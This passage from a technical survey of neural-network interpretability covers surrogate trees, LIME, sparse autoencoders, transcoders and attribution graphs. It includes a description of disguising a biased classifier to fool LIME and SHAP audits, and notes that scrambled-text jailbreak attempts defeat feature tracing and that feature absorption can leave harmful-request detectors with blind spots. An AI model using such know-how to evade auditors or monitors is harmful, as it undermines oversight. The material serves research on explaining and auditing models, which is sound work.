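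5. Find the single condition that best separates the network's answers, then try to improve it by adding more conditions to make an M-of-N question.
6. Split the leaf, and close any new leaf on which the network almost certainly gives only one answer.
7. Repeat from step 3 until no open leaves remain or the tree reaches its size limit.

For example, a leaf that receives 40% of inputs with 90% fidelity scores 0.04, and one that receives 10% with 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits the second leaf first. M-of-N questions keep the tree small. A tree can test "at least two of A, B and C" with one such question, but it needs five questions if each checks only one input.

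Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most 40 hidden neurons and limited the trees to 15 questions. They compared its trees with ones that C4.5 grew directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
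| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On protein-coding DNA, C4.5 needed 155 questions.

The trees are less useful for explaining the networks' mistakes. On the promoter task, the tree and the network disagree on 14.3% of cases. The task has only two possible answers, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. The network is 3 percentage points more accurate, so the tree is right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of cases. The network is wrong on only 9.4% of cases, so the tree fails to reproduce about 60% of its errors. On the heart disease task, the same calculation shows that the tree fails to reproduce only about 10% of the network's errors.

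### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton's trees use a weighted sum of all the inputs at each branching point. The probability of taking the right-hand branch is

p = σ(β(w·x + b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply it rises. Each leaf holds a fixed list of class probabilities. To classify an input, the program finds the leaf with the highest path probability and uses its list. Averaging over all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then have to include all 255 branching points of a tree of depth 8, instead of the eight on one path.

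Gradient descent trains the whole tree at once. The targets combine the true labels with the network's predicted probabilities, which carry more information than a label alone.

| Data | Tree trained on labels only | Tree trained with a network's help | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four positions | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

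These accuracies also put limits on fidelity. On digits, the tree and the network must agree on between 96.0% and 97.6% of test images. On letters, they can agree on at most 85.1%.

Each branching point in the digit tree has 784 weights, one per pixel, so it is as densely connected as a neuron in the first layer of an MLP. People can interpret it because the weights form a picture. In one tree, a branching point that separates 3s from 8s checks for ink in the two places where an 8 is closed and a 3 is open. The first branching point for Connect Four separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. Weights on inputs with no spatial layout would not form such a picture. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, a 2026 paper, trains soft trees directly instead of having them imitate a separate network, then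 converts them to trees of yes-or-no questions and prunes them.

### Fitting formulas to parts of a network

Symbolic regression fits a formula instead of a tree. It searches for both the formula's form and its constants by combining inputs and numbers with operations such as addition and multiplication (*Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, 2026). The search usually becomes exponentially harder as the number of inputs grows, so researchers often apply the method to small parts of a network.

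*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2020) trains networks to predict the accelerations of simulated particles. One MLP computes a "message" for each pair of particles. The network adds up each particle's messages, and a second MLP turns the total into an acceleration. Forces in physics add up the same way, so the researchers could look for a force law in the first MLP alone. If each MLP has a billion candidate formulas, searching for the two formulas separately means testing two billion candidates instead of 10¹⁸ combinations.

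The networks had to be trained for this purpose. When each message contained 100 numbers and nothing encouraged the network to use fewer, the true forces explained at most 3.6% of the variance in the main message components. Limiting messages to two or three numbers, to match the dimensions of the simulation, raised this to at least 94.7%. A penalty on large messages worked about as well for six of the eight simulations compared, but failed for the two with electric charges.

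In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) automated this process for many kinds of network. In one experiment, they trained an MLP on a single trajectory of a chaotic system and replaced it with formulas. The MLP predicted that trajectory better, but the formulas had much lower average errors over 200 new trajectories. This makes the formulas more useful for physics, but they explain the MLP less well because they do not reproduce its errors on new trajectories.

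Tan and colleagues also replaced between one and seven MLP layers in a language model with formulas, which made the model 2% to 19% faster. They first had to compress the layers' activations into fewer dimensions. At most settings, compression alone harmed the model's predictions almost as much as compression and formulas together. The main obstacle was therefore the number of inputs. Transcoders try to overcome it by using many sparse features instead of short formulas.

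### Fitting a line around one input

A local surrogate can be much simpler because it only has to match the network near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method, LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations:

1. Divide the input x into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
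2. Make samples by removing random parts, for example by greying out patches.
3. Run the network on each sample z and record its output f(z).
4. Weight each sample by its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model g to the weighted samples.

The general objective is to minimise L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g fits and Ω measures how complex it is. For the linear version,

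L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

and Ω forbids more than K nonzero coefficients. LIME approximates the solution by first choosing K parts with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fitting their coefficients.

The weighting affects what the coefficients mean. For the earlier function, where either of two inputs is enough, we can explain the output at (1, 1) by fitting a linear model to the four input combinations, each used once. With equal weights, the best fit gives each input a coefficient of 0.5, the same as its Shapley value. If removing one input cuts a sample's weight to a tenth and removing both cuts it to a hundredth, the coefficients fall to 0.09, close to the score of 0 that each input gets when it is removed alone.

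Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten features for any prediction, and it found over 90% of those features on average. They acknowledged that image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro," because the colour is everywhere in the image. They also noted that a linear model may fit badly if the network is highly nonlinear even near the input.

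### Functions that defeat small surrogates

Exclusive or (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is on. Its average output is ½ whether either input is on or off. The best linear fit over the four possible input pairs therefore has slopes of zero, always predicts ½, and explains none of the variance. A decision tree that checks x₁ and then x₂ reproduces XOR exactly with four leaves.

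Weighting the points toward (1, 1), as in the LIME example, gives a slope of −0.82 for both inputs, which correctly shows that removing either one would raise the output. But the fitted linear model predicts 1.65 when both inputs are off, and the true output is 0.

A tree must be very large to represent parity, which extends XOR to k inputs and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on. Changing any single input changes the answer. If a path through the tree skips an input, half the patterns that reach its leaf are odd and half are even, so the leaf is right only half the time. An exact tree must therefore check every input on every path, which takes 2ᵏ leaves. Even when some errors are allowed, a much smaller tree does little better than guessing. For 20 inputs, a tree with 1,000 leaves can be right on at most 50.05% of patterns.

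A dense network can compute the parity of k binary inputs with only k hidden neurons. For example, the four-neuron zigzag described earlier outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 for inputs of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If each hidden neuron sums the same four binary inputs, the zigzag outputs their parity.

A surrogate can avoid this exponential growth only by giving up accuracy or by exploiting structure in the function. Parity has such structure, but a tree that checks one input at a time cannot use it. A flowchart that merges branches with the same running parity needs only 39 questions for 20 inputs.

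Using the network's internal representation can also make a surrogate easier to find. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that extracts decision trees in polynomial time, faster than known methods that use only data or queries. It assumes that the internal representation encodes the tree's intermediate steps in a simple linear form. The algorithm speeds up the search when a small tree exists, but parity has no small exact tree.

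### The case against imperfect copies

Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful surrogate would make the network unnecessary, because people could use the surrogate instead. If a surrogate agrees with the network 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and she concludes that people who cannot tell which ones are wrong can trust neither model. A surrogate also gives engineers two models to troubleshoot instead of one. She suggests calling many such explanations "summaries of predictions."

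Rudin's example of a rearrest model that does not use race, described earlier, reflects a real dispute over a commercial system called COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race directly.

Frosst and Hinton accept the first part of this argument, since they propose using the tree in place of the network. The network still helps train the tree. But replacing their digit-recognition network with the tree would roughly quadruple the error rate, from 0.79% to 3.24%.

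The 90% figure is less damaging if people can run both models, because they can discard the surrogate's explanation whenever the two answers differ. However, this check tests only fidelity, not faithfulness, so it does not resolve the dispute over COMPAS.

### Explanations that change from run to run

LIME draws new random samples each time, so repeated runs can give different explanations for the same prediction. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured this on a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs. They ran LIME 20 times for each of two patients, with 1,000 samples per run. Two runs chose the same top input only 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for the other. Two runs' top-five lists typically shared one or two inputs.

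Their solution, S-LIME, compares the two leading candidates each time it adds an input and draws more samples if the difference between them is not statistically clear. With up to 100,000 samples, it chose the same top input in every run for both patients. Extra samples cannot determine the order of two inputs that matter equally. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear model with a few inputs may be unsuitable for a recurrent network, in which case a stable explanation could still be wrong.

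The explanation also depends on what replaces the missing parts of an input, even when more samples are used. *GLIME* (2023) compared six replacements for image patches, including black, white and the patch's average colour. Even with over 2,000 samples, the overlap between the resulting lists of important patches stayed below 0.7, measured as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either list.

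### Hiding a biased model

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can exploit the artificial samples these methods create to disguise a biased classifier. They built classifiers that decided entirely by a sensitive feature, such as race or gender, and trained a detector to distinguish real records from artificial samples. The disguised classifier used the biased rule for records that looked real and a harmless rule for everything else.

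The table shows results for disguises that used one harmless feature. A disguise worked on a case if the sensitive feature no longer ranked as the most important. The last two columns show how often the disguised classifier made the same decision as the biased one on real records.

| Data | Worked against LIME | Worked against SHAP | Same decisions, LIME version | Same decisions, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
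| Criminal risk | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Crime in communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, while an irrelevant feature's coefficient went from 0 to 0.42.

An honest developer would not build such a detector, but the attack exposes a general weakness in LIME, whose explanations depend partly on how a model treats inputs that would never occur in practice. TREPAN may have a similar problem, because it draws each input's value separately and can produce unrealistic combinations.

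More realistic samples should make the attack harder. SLIME, an extension of LIME that Tan and colleagues include in SymTorch, fits a formula to real records near the input as well as to artificial samples. It matched networks better than LIME on eight datasets, but that comparison did not involve deliberate deception.

An auditor could also detect the bias in these classifiers without an explanation method. The biased rule for criminal risk labels every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, so a table of decisions by race would reveal it. The disguise cannot prevent this, because it must leave most decisions on real records unchanged. A subtler bias that works through inputs correlated with race would be harder to detect this way.

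### Using surrogates for narrower questions

A surrogate can be useful without explaining the whole network if it suggests an error that people can check. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf, but no husky, had snow behind it. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so some of the change may have come from seeing the photographs again.

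Another of their classifiers separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy, but scored only 57.3% on websites about the same subjects. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting," which came from the message headers. Removing many of the misleading features and retraining raised its accuracy on the websites to 69.0%. That improvement supports LIME's diagnosis, even if its linear model doesn't describe everything the classifier does.

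A formula fitted to a network's predictions can also answer a narrow question, even if it doesn't match the network's internal computation. Tan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Vafa and colleagues examined transformers that accurately predicted the motion of planets. Symbolic regression on the predictions produced different force laws for different samples, instead of Newton's law of gravitation. This showed that the accurate predictions were not evidence that the transformers had learned Newton's law.

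## Decomposing activations into features

Frosst and Hinton trained a tree instead of trying to read a network neuron by neuron. Another approach is to keep the network but describe its activations in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. Even where superposition makes rules about neurons unreadable, this description could be short if only a few features are active at a time. A layer might have a million features, but a reader would only need to know about the hundred or so active on the current word. Nobody knows the directions in advance, so a program has to learn them from the network's activations.

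### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the layer it describes. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f₁, …, fₘ, and its decoder uses them to rebuild x as a sum of learned directions d₁, …, dₘ, each of length 1. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this version:

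f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here Wₑ holds the encoder's weights, and b_d and bₑ are biases. Training adjusts all of these and the directions to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

over many activation vectors. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much error the SAE may accept in exchange for less feature activity.

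The toy model with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows why the penalty is necessary. The directions add up to zero, so feature activations of (1, 0, 0), (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (3, 2, 2) all reconstruct the vector (1, 0) exactly. Their penalties are λ, 2.5λ and 7λ, so training pushes the activations toward the first set, which has only one active feature.

The penalty also makes active features fire too weakly. If the one active feature fires at 1 − s instead of 1, the loss is s² + λ(1 − s), which is lowest at s = λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the feature settles at 0.9. TopK selection avoids this shrinkage by keeping the k largest encoder totals and setting the rest to zero, which limits the number of active features without a penalty. Its drawback is that it uses the same k for simple and complicated inputs.

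Even with the right directions, an encoder can compute the wrong feature values from the activations. In the table, the encoder and decoder both use the three directions and have no biases.

| True feature strengths | Activation vector | Encoder totals | After ReLU | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |
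| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.8, 0) | 0.12 |

In the last row, the SAE misses the weaker feature. TopK with k = 1 would also lose one of the two features in the middle row and raise the error there to 0.75. This interference is weaker in real layers, which have many more dimensions.

A slower algorithm could search for the sparsest description of each vector, but finding it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does so efficiently in general. Bricken and colleagues had another reason to avoid strong search methods, which might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder computes weighted sums followed by a ReLU, much like the network's own layers, so the network can probably access the features that the encoder finds.

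### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a language model with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They concluded that the typical feature was interpretable and that features were better units of analysis than neurons. Some features stopped firing during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to match vectors that the SAE reconstructed poorly. They looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working but found none satisfactory.

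Bricken and colleagues had first tried to avoid the problem by training models with very sparse activations, in the extreme with only one neuron on at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. A simple example shows why. Suppose four features are equally common, never occur together, and each predicts a different next word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model predicts that word perfectly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features. Bricken and colleagues expected an SAE to avoid this pressure because it trains on squared error instead of word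 prediction.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes similar work from the same period. It was not yet clear whether the method would work beyond small models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the residual stream at a middle layer, and found features that responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. Willison's blog post of the same title highlights a group of features related to flattery, including one for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise. Anthropic also temporarily released a version of the model, Golden Gate Claude, in which engineers had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

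The names of such features can be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* praises the work but objects that researchers named features after the texts that activate them most strongly. According to this critique, most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge.

Later work on arithmetic, one of the few subjects where features can be checked exhaustively, supports the worry. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) checked features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so they knew exactly which sums made each one fire. They found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling the same features from example texts. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum that ends in 5.

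### Transcoders

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in the network. It doesn't show how an MLP layer turns the features it receives into the features it produces, because that computation still runs through all the layer's neurons. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but is trained to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, so its features can replace the neurons.

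Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, whose features read from one layer and write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features there are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ),

and the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ.

JumpReLU leaves a total unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The loss again combines squared error with a sparsity penalty. The penalty for each feature is proportional to tanh(c · ‖w‖ · a), where c is a constant, w contains all the feature's output weights, and a is its activation. Because tanh levels off, strengthening an already strongly active feature adds little to the penalty, so the total penalty is closer to a count of active features.

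Letting each feature write to many layers shortens the explanation. When separate transcoders replaced each layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features that activated one another. The CLT merged them into features at the first layer. In graphs of a single prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. But if the original model strengthens "Copenhagen" over several layers, the shorter path misdescribes how the model computes the answer.

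The researchers trained CLTs on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the results for the largest one on each, where a token is a word or word fragment:

| Model | Features | Average active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

When the CLT replaced every MLP layer in the small model, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy prompts, on which the original was more than 80% confident, and prompts it got wrong. Still, a replacement that predicts a different token on half of the test prompts is a poor substitute for the whole model. Errors in early layers give later features inputs unlike those in training, which leads to further errors.

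### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues deal with these errors by explaining one prompt at a time:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the scaling factors in its normalisation layers.
2. Compute the CLT's features from the same run. At each layer and token, add a correction equal to whatever the CLT fails to rebuild.
3. Fix the attention patterns and scaling factors at their recorded values.
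4. Make a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature, each correction and each likely output. The nodes for corrections are the error nodes.
5. Connect each node s to every later node t that it affects directly, with an edge of strength A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t).

In the last step, aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the sum of all the linear routes from s's output to t's input, including those through the fixed attention patterns. Because the routes between features are all linear, each feature's total before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. If a feature with activation 2 connects to another with a weight of 0.5, that edge adds 1 to the total. Edges of 0.6 and −0.3 from two other nodes would bring the total to 1.3.

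The corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two compute it in the same way. Error nodes also explain nothing, and because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, a trace that reaches one has to stop.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the program takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales so that the edges into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If "say Austin" gets 0.5 of its input from "Texas," and "Texas" gets 0.4 of its input from "Dallas," that path gives "Dallas" an influence of 0.2 on "say Austin." Adding up paths of every length gives

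B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A is now the matrix of rescaled edges and I is the identity matrix. The program keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

The researchers compared four pruning thresholds on one prompt about an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features and tokens still in the graph, rather than from errors and deleted nodes.

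| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to read at a glance therefore leaves out a lot. Researchers outside Anthropic can make such graphs with the library from the company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which supports several open-weight models. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses this library with similar settings, keeping features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and edges that account for 95%.

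### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin." The model might work out the state first, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

Researchers sorted the features into groups by hand. In the resulting graph, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes naming a capital. Features for "Dallas" activate a "Texas" group. Both groups feed a group that promotes the word "Austin." The graph also contains a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin," so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

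The researchers then tested this account in the original model by setting each group's activations to a negative multiple of their normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

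The researchers ran a more specific test by swapping one state's features for another's. The same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" gave a similar graph, with "California" in the middle. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento." This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Replacing Texas with places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this computation.

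Changes in the model's answers are better evidence here than changes in other features. The intervention holds activations at altered values up to a chosen layer, and before that layer, its effects on other features automatically agree with the graph's direct edges. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to outputs. In a test on rhyming poems, they inserted features for a planned final word, either "rabbit" or "green," before the model wrote the second line. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

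These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically and found that the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they disturbed the original model and the replacement in the same way, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a single link in a graph is more reliable than a long chain.

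Fixing the attention patterns causes some of the failures. When asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku chooses B. The graph traces this answer to features on the tokens around "B," but doesn't show why the model chose them, because it does so by directing its attention to the correct option. Graphs also omit inactive features unless a researcher adds them. Some of Haiku's features promote saying that it can't answer, and other features suppress them when the model recognises a name. Explaining a wrong answer may require knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

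### The replacement is also densely connected

An attribution graph explains the model's computation on a single prompt. Explaining the model in general would require the weights between features, which are as dense as the connections they replace. Every CLT feature writes to the same residual stream that later features read, so nearly every feature has some weight to nearly every later one. The part of the weight from feature i to feature j that doesn't depend on the prompt is the dot product of what i writes before j's layer and the direction j reads.

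Many of these weights have no effect in practice, because they join features that never fire together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming a game, many had no clear relation to games. They got a more sensible list by multiplying each weight by

E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ],

where E is an average over many texts. If two features never fire together, the top of the fraction is zero and the connection disappears. Unfortunately, this also hides suppression. If one feature always keeps another from firing, the two never fire together, and the measure gives their connection a strength of zero.

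Restricting the subject to addition worked better. Most connections made sense among features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems. Features for the two numbers led to features for combinations such as "6 + 9," and these led to features for properties of the sum. The middle stage is necessary because a single feature, like a single neuron, cannot detect a sum of exactly 5 directly from the two numbers. If its total input is above the threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be above the threshold for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same number as the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3.

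### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

SAEs and transcoders are used to find patterns in activations, but a neuron's activation can differ from its effect on the output. In the three-input network from Kolárik and colleagues, the score for class 1 is h₁ − 4h₂. At the input (2, 4, 1), the hidden activations are 5 and 1, so the neurons contribute 5 and −4 to the score. The second neuron cancels most of the first neuron's contribution, although it is less active.

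*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains an SAE on contributions. Its method, CODEC, uses integrated gradients to score how much each hidden neuron adds to the network's output for its top class. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, CODEC adds up the scores within each channel, a set of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. The SAE learns "modes," groups of channels that tend to contribute together, from these totals for 50,000 images. It explained 85% of the variance in contributions, about the same as the 84% that another SAE explained in activations.

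To test the modes, the researchers found the one most correlated with each class and either removed its most important channels or kept only those. For black widow spiders, they used the two best modes. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than activation modes, and removing fewer channels stopped the network from recognising a class.

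Part of this advantage is expected, because the contribution scores measure effects on the network's chosen class and so give the SAE trained on them information about the answer that activations alone do not. Melander and colleagues also took the test images from the set they had used to learn and select the modes, though this applied to both kinds of mode.

Their results on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, support the distinction more strongly. In the residual stream, activation modes correlated more closely with classes than contribution modes did. Yet in the later half of the network, removing the channels in an activation mode harmed other classes more than the class it seemed to represent. Contribution modes did identify channels the network needed to recognise the target class. Melander and colleagues suggest that some units carry information about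 a class while working against it, as some inhibitory nerve cells do. If so, labelling those units by what activates them would describe the opposite of their role.

The effects in the transformer were weaker overall than in ResNet-50. The researchers also applied CODEC to networks that predict how cells in the retina respond to natural scenes, where combinations of modes accounted for changes in what a cell responds to. For language models, they have only measured how long it takes to compute contributions. On a model with 5.44 billion parameters, integrated gradients took about 8 seconds for an input of 128 tokens, and a simpler gradient method took 0.72 seconds. They left training SAEs on these contributions to future work.

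### Missing, split and absorbed features

A reconstruction error of 21.7% can be spread unevenly across explanations and concentrated where an explanation is most needed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled capitalization and spelling, and Haiku refused. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had set off the refusal. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text like this, and a dictionary trained on ordinary text is likely to do badly on it.

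A larger dictionary reduces the error but tends to worsen feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace one general feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, although the CLT had many features that promote "during" in particular contexts. The features became less general as the dictionary grew.

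Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a specific feature replaces a general one in some of the cases the general one should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty. Suppose that "US city" and "New York" are directions at right angles, and that both have a strength of 1 in texts about New York. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 2λ. If the "New York" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same vector alone with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The "US city" feature is then inactive for New York. TopK also favors absorption, since using one feature instead of two frees a place for another. Longer training on the same loss will not remove absorption, because absorption lowers the loss.

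This matters if someone uses a feature as a detector. A feature for harmful requests could look right in every example an auditor checks and still fail to activate on one kind of harmful request that has its own feature.

Ameisen and colleagues work around splitting by grouping related features by hand, as in the Dallas graph. They describe this as laborious and likely to lose information. Results from CODEC suggest that grouping can recover a stable unit. When Melander and colleagues changed the dictionary size, the number of modes related to black widows changed, but the sum of those modes stayed very similar. They had class labels to identify which modes belonged together, but such labels are rarely available for a language model.

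Other proposals change the dictionary. A "Matryoshka" SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to rebuild the activations without the features outside it. The smallest dictionary has to do this with only a few features, which encourages general features without exceptions. A "meta-SAE" is trained on the directions of an existing SAE and breaks them into more general parts. Ameisen and colleagues think Matryoshka SAEs may help, but did not test either method on their own transcoders.

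Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) doubt that better dictionaries will be enough. Transcoders approximate a layer with functions of a different form from the network's own, which makes it hard to relate their features to the network's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposes the weights themselves and reports less feature splitting than with transcoders on a small language model.

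## Decomposing the weights

Some researchers argue that an explanation of a network should describe its weights, because the weights determine what it computes. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, point out that training builds everything a network can do into its weights, so the weights are a natural place to look for its working parts, or mechanisms. For instance, if a model has memorised that the sky is blue, they expect some pattern of weights, possibly spread across several layers, to store that fact. Setting the pattern to zero should affect only the inputs for which the model uses the fact.

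Single neurons are often polysemantic, so researchers who decompose the weights look instead for parameter components. These are vectors that add up to the network's weights, and each carries out one part of the network's computation.

### Many ways to split a matrix

The simplest piece of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ. It measures how far the input points along v and writes that amount along u. The two-by-two identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, splits into such pieces along the axes or along the diagonals. With a semicolon between rows, the two splits are

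[1, 0; 0, 1] = [1, 0; 0, 0] + [0, 0; 0, 1]

[1, 0; 0, 1] = [½, ½; ½, ½] + [½, −½; −½, ½]

For the input (3, 0), the axis pieces output (3, 0) and (0, 0), so a program could delete the piece that outputs zero. The diagonal pieces output (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), and both are necessary. If every input lies along one of the two axes, the axis split gives the shorter description, because it needs one piece per input and the diagonal split needs two. The reverse is true if every input lies along a diagonal. The matrix is the same in both cases, so its weights alone do not determine which split is better.

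### From gradient estimates to ablations

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), gives each component one value for every weight in the network. It trains the components with three losses:

- Faithfulness penalises the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.
- Minimality uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output for a given input. It runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components and penalises any change in the output.
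- Simplicity penalises the rank of the matrices in the active components, which favours components that use few directions and few layers.

"Faithfulness" here means only that the components add up to the original network's weights. Since different computations can produce the same output, Braun and colleagues sometimes also train the reduced network to match some of the original's hidden activations.

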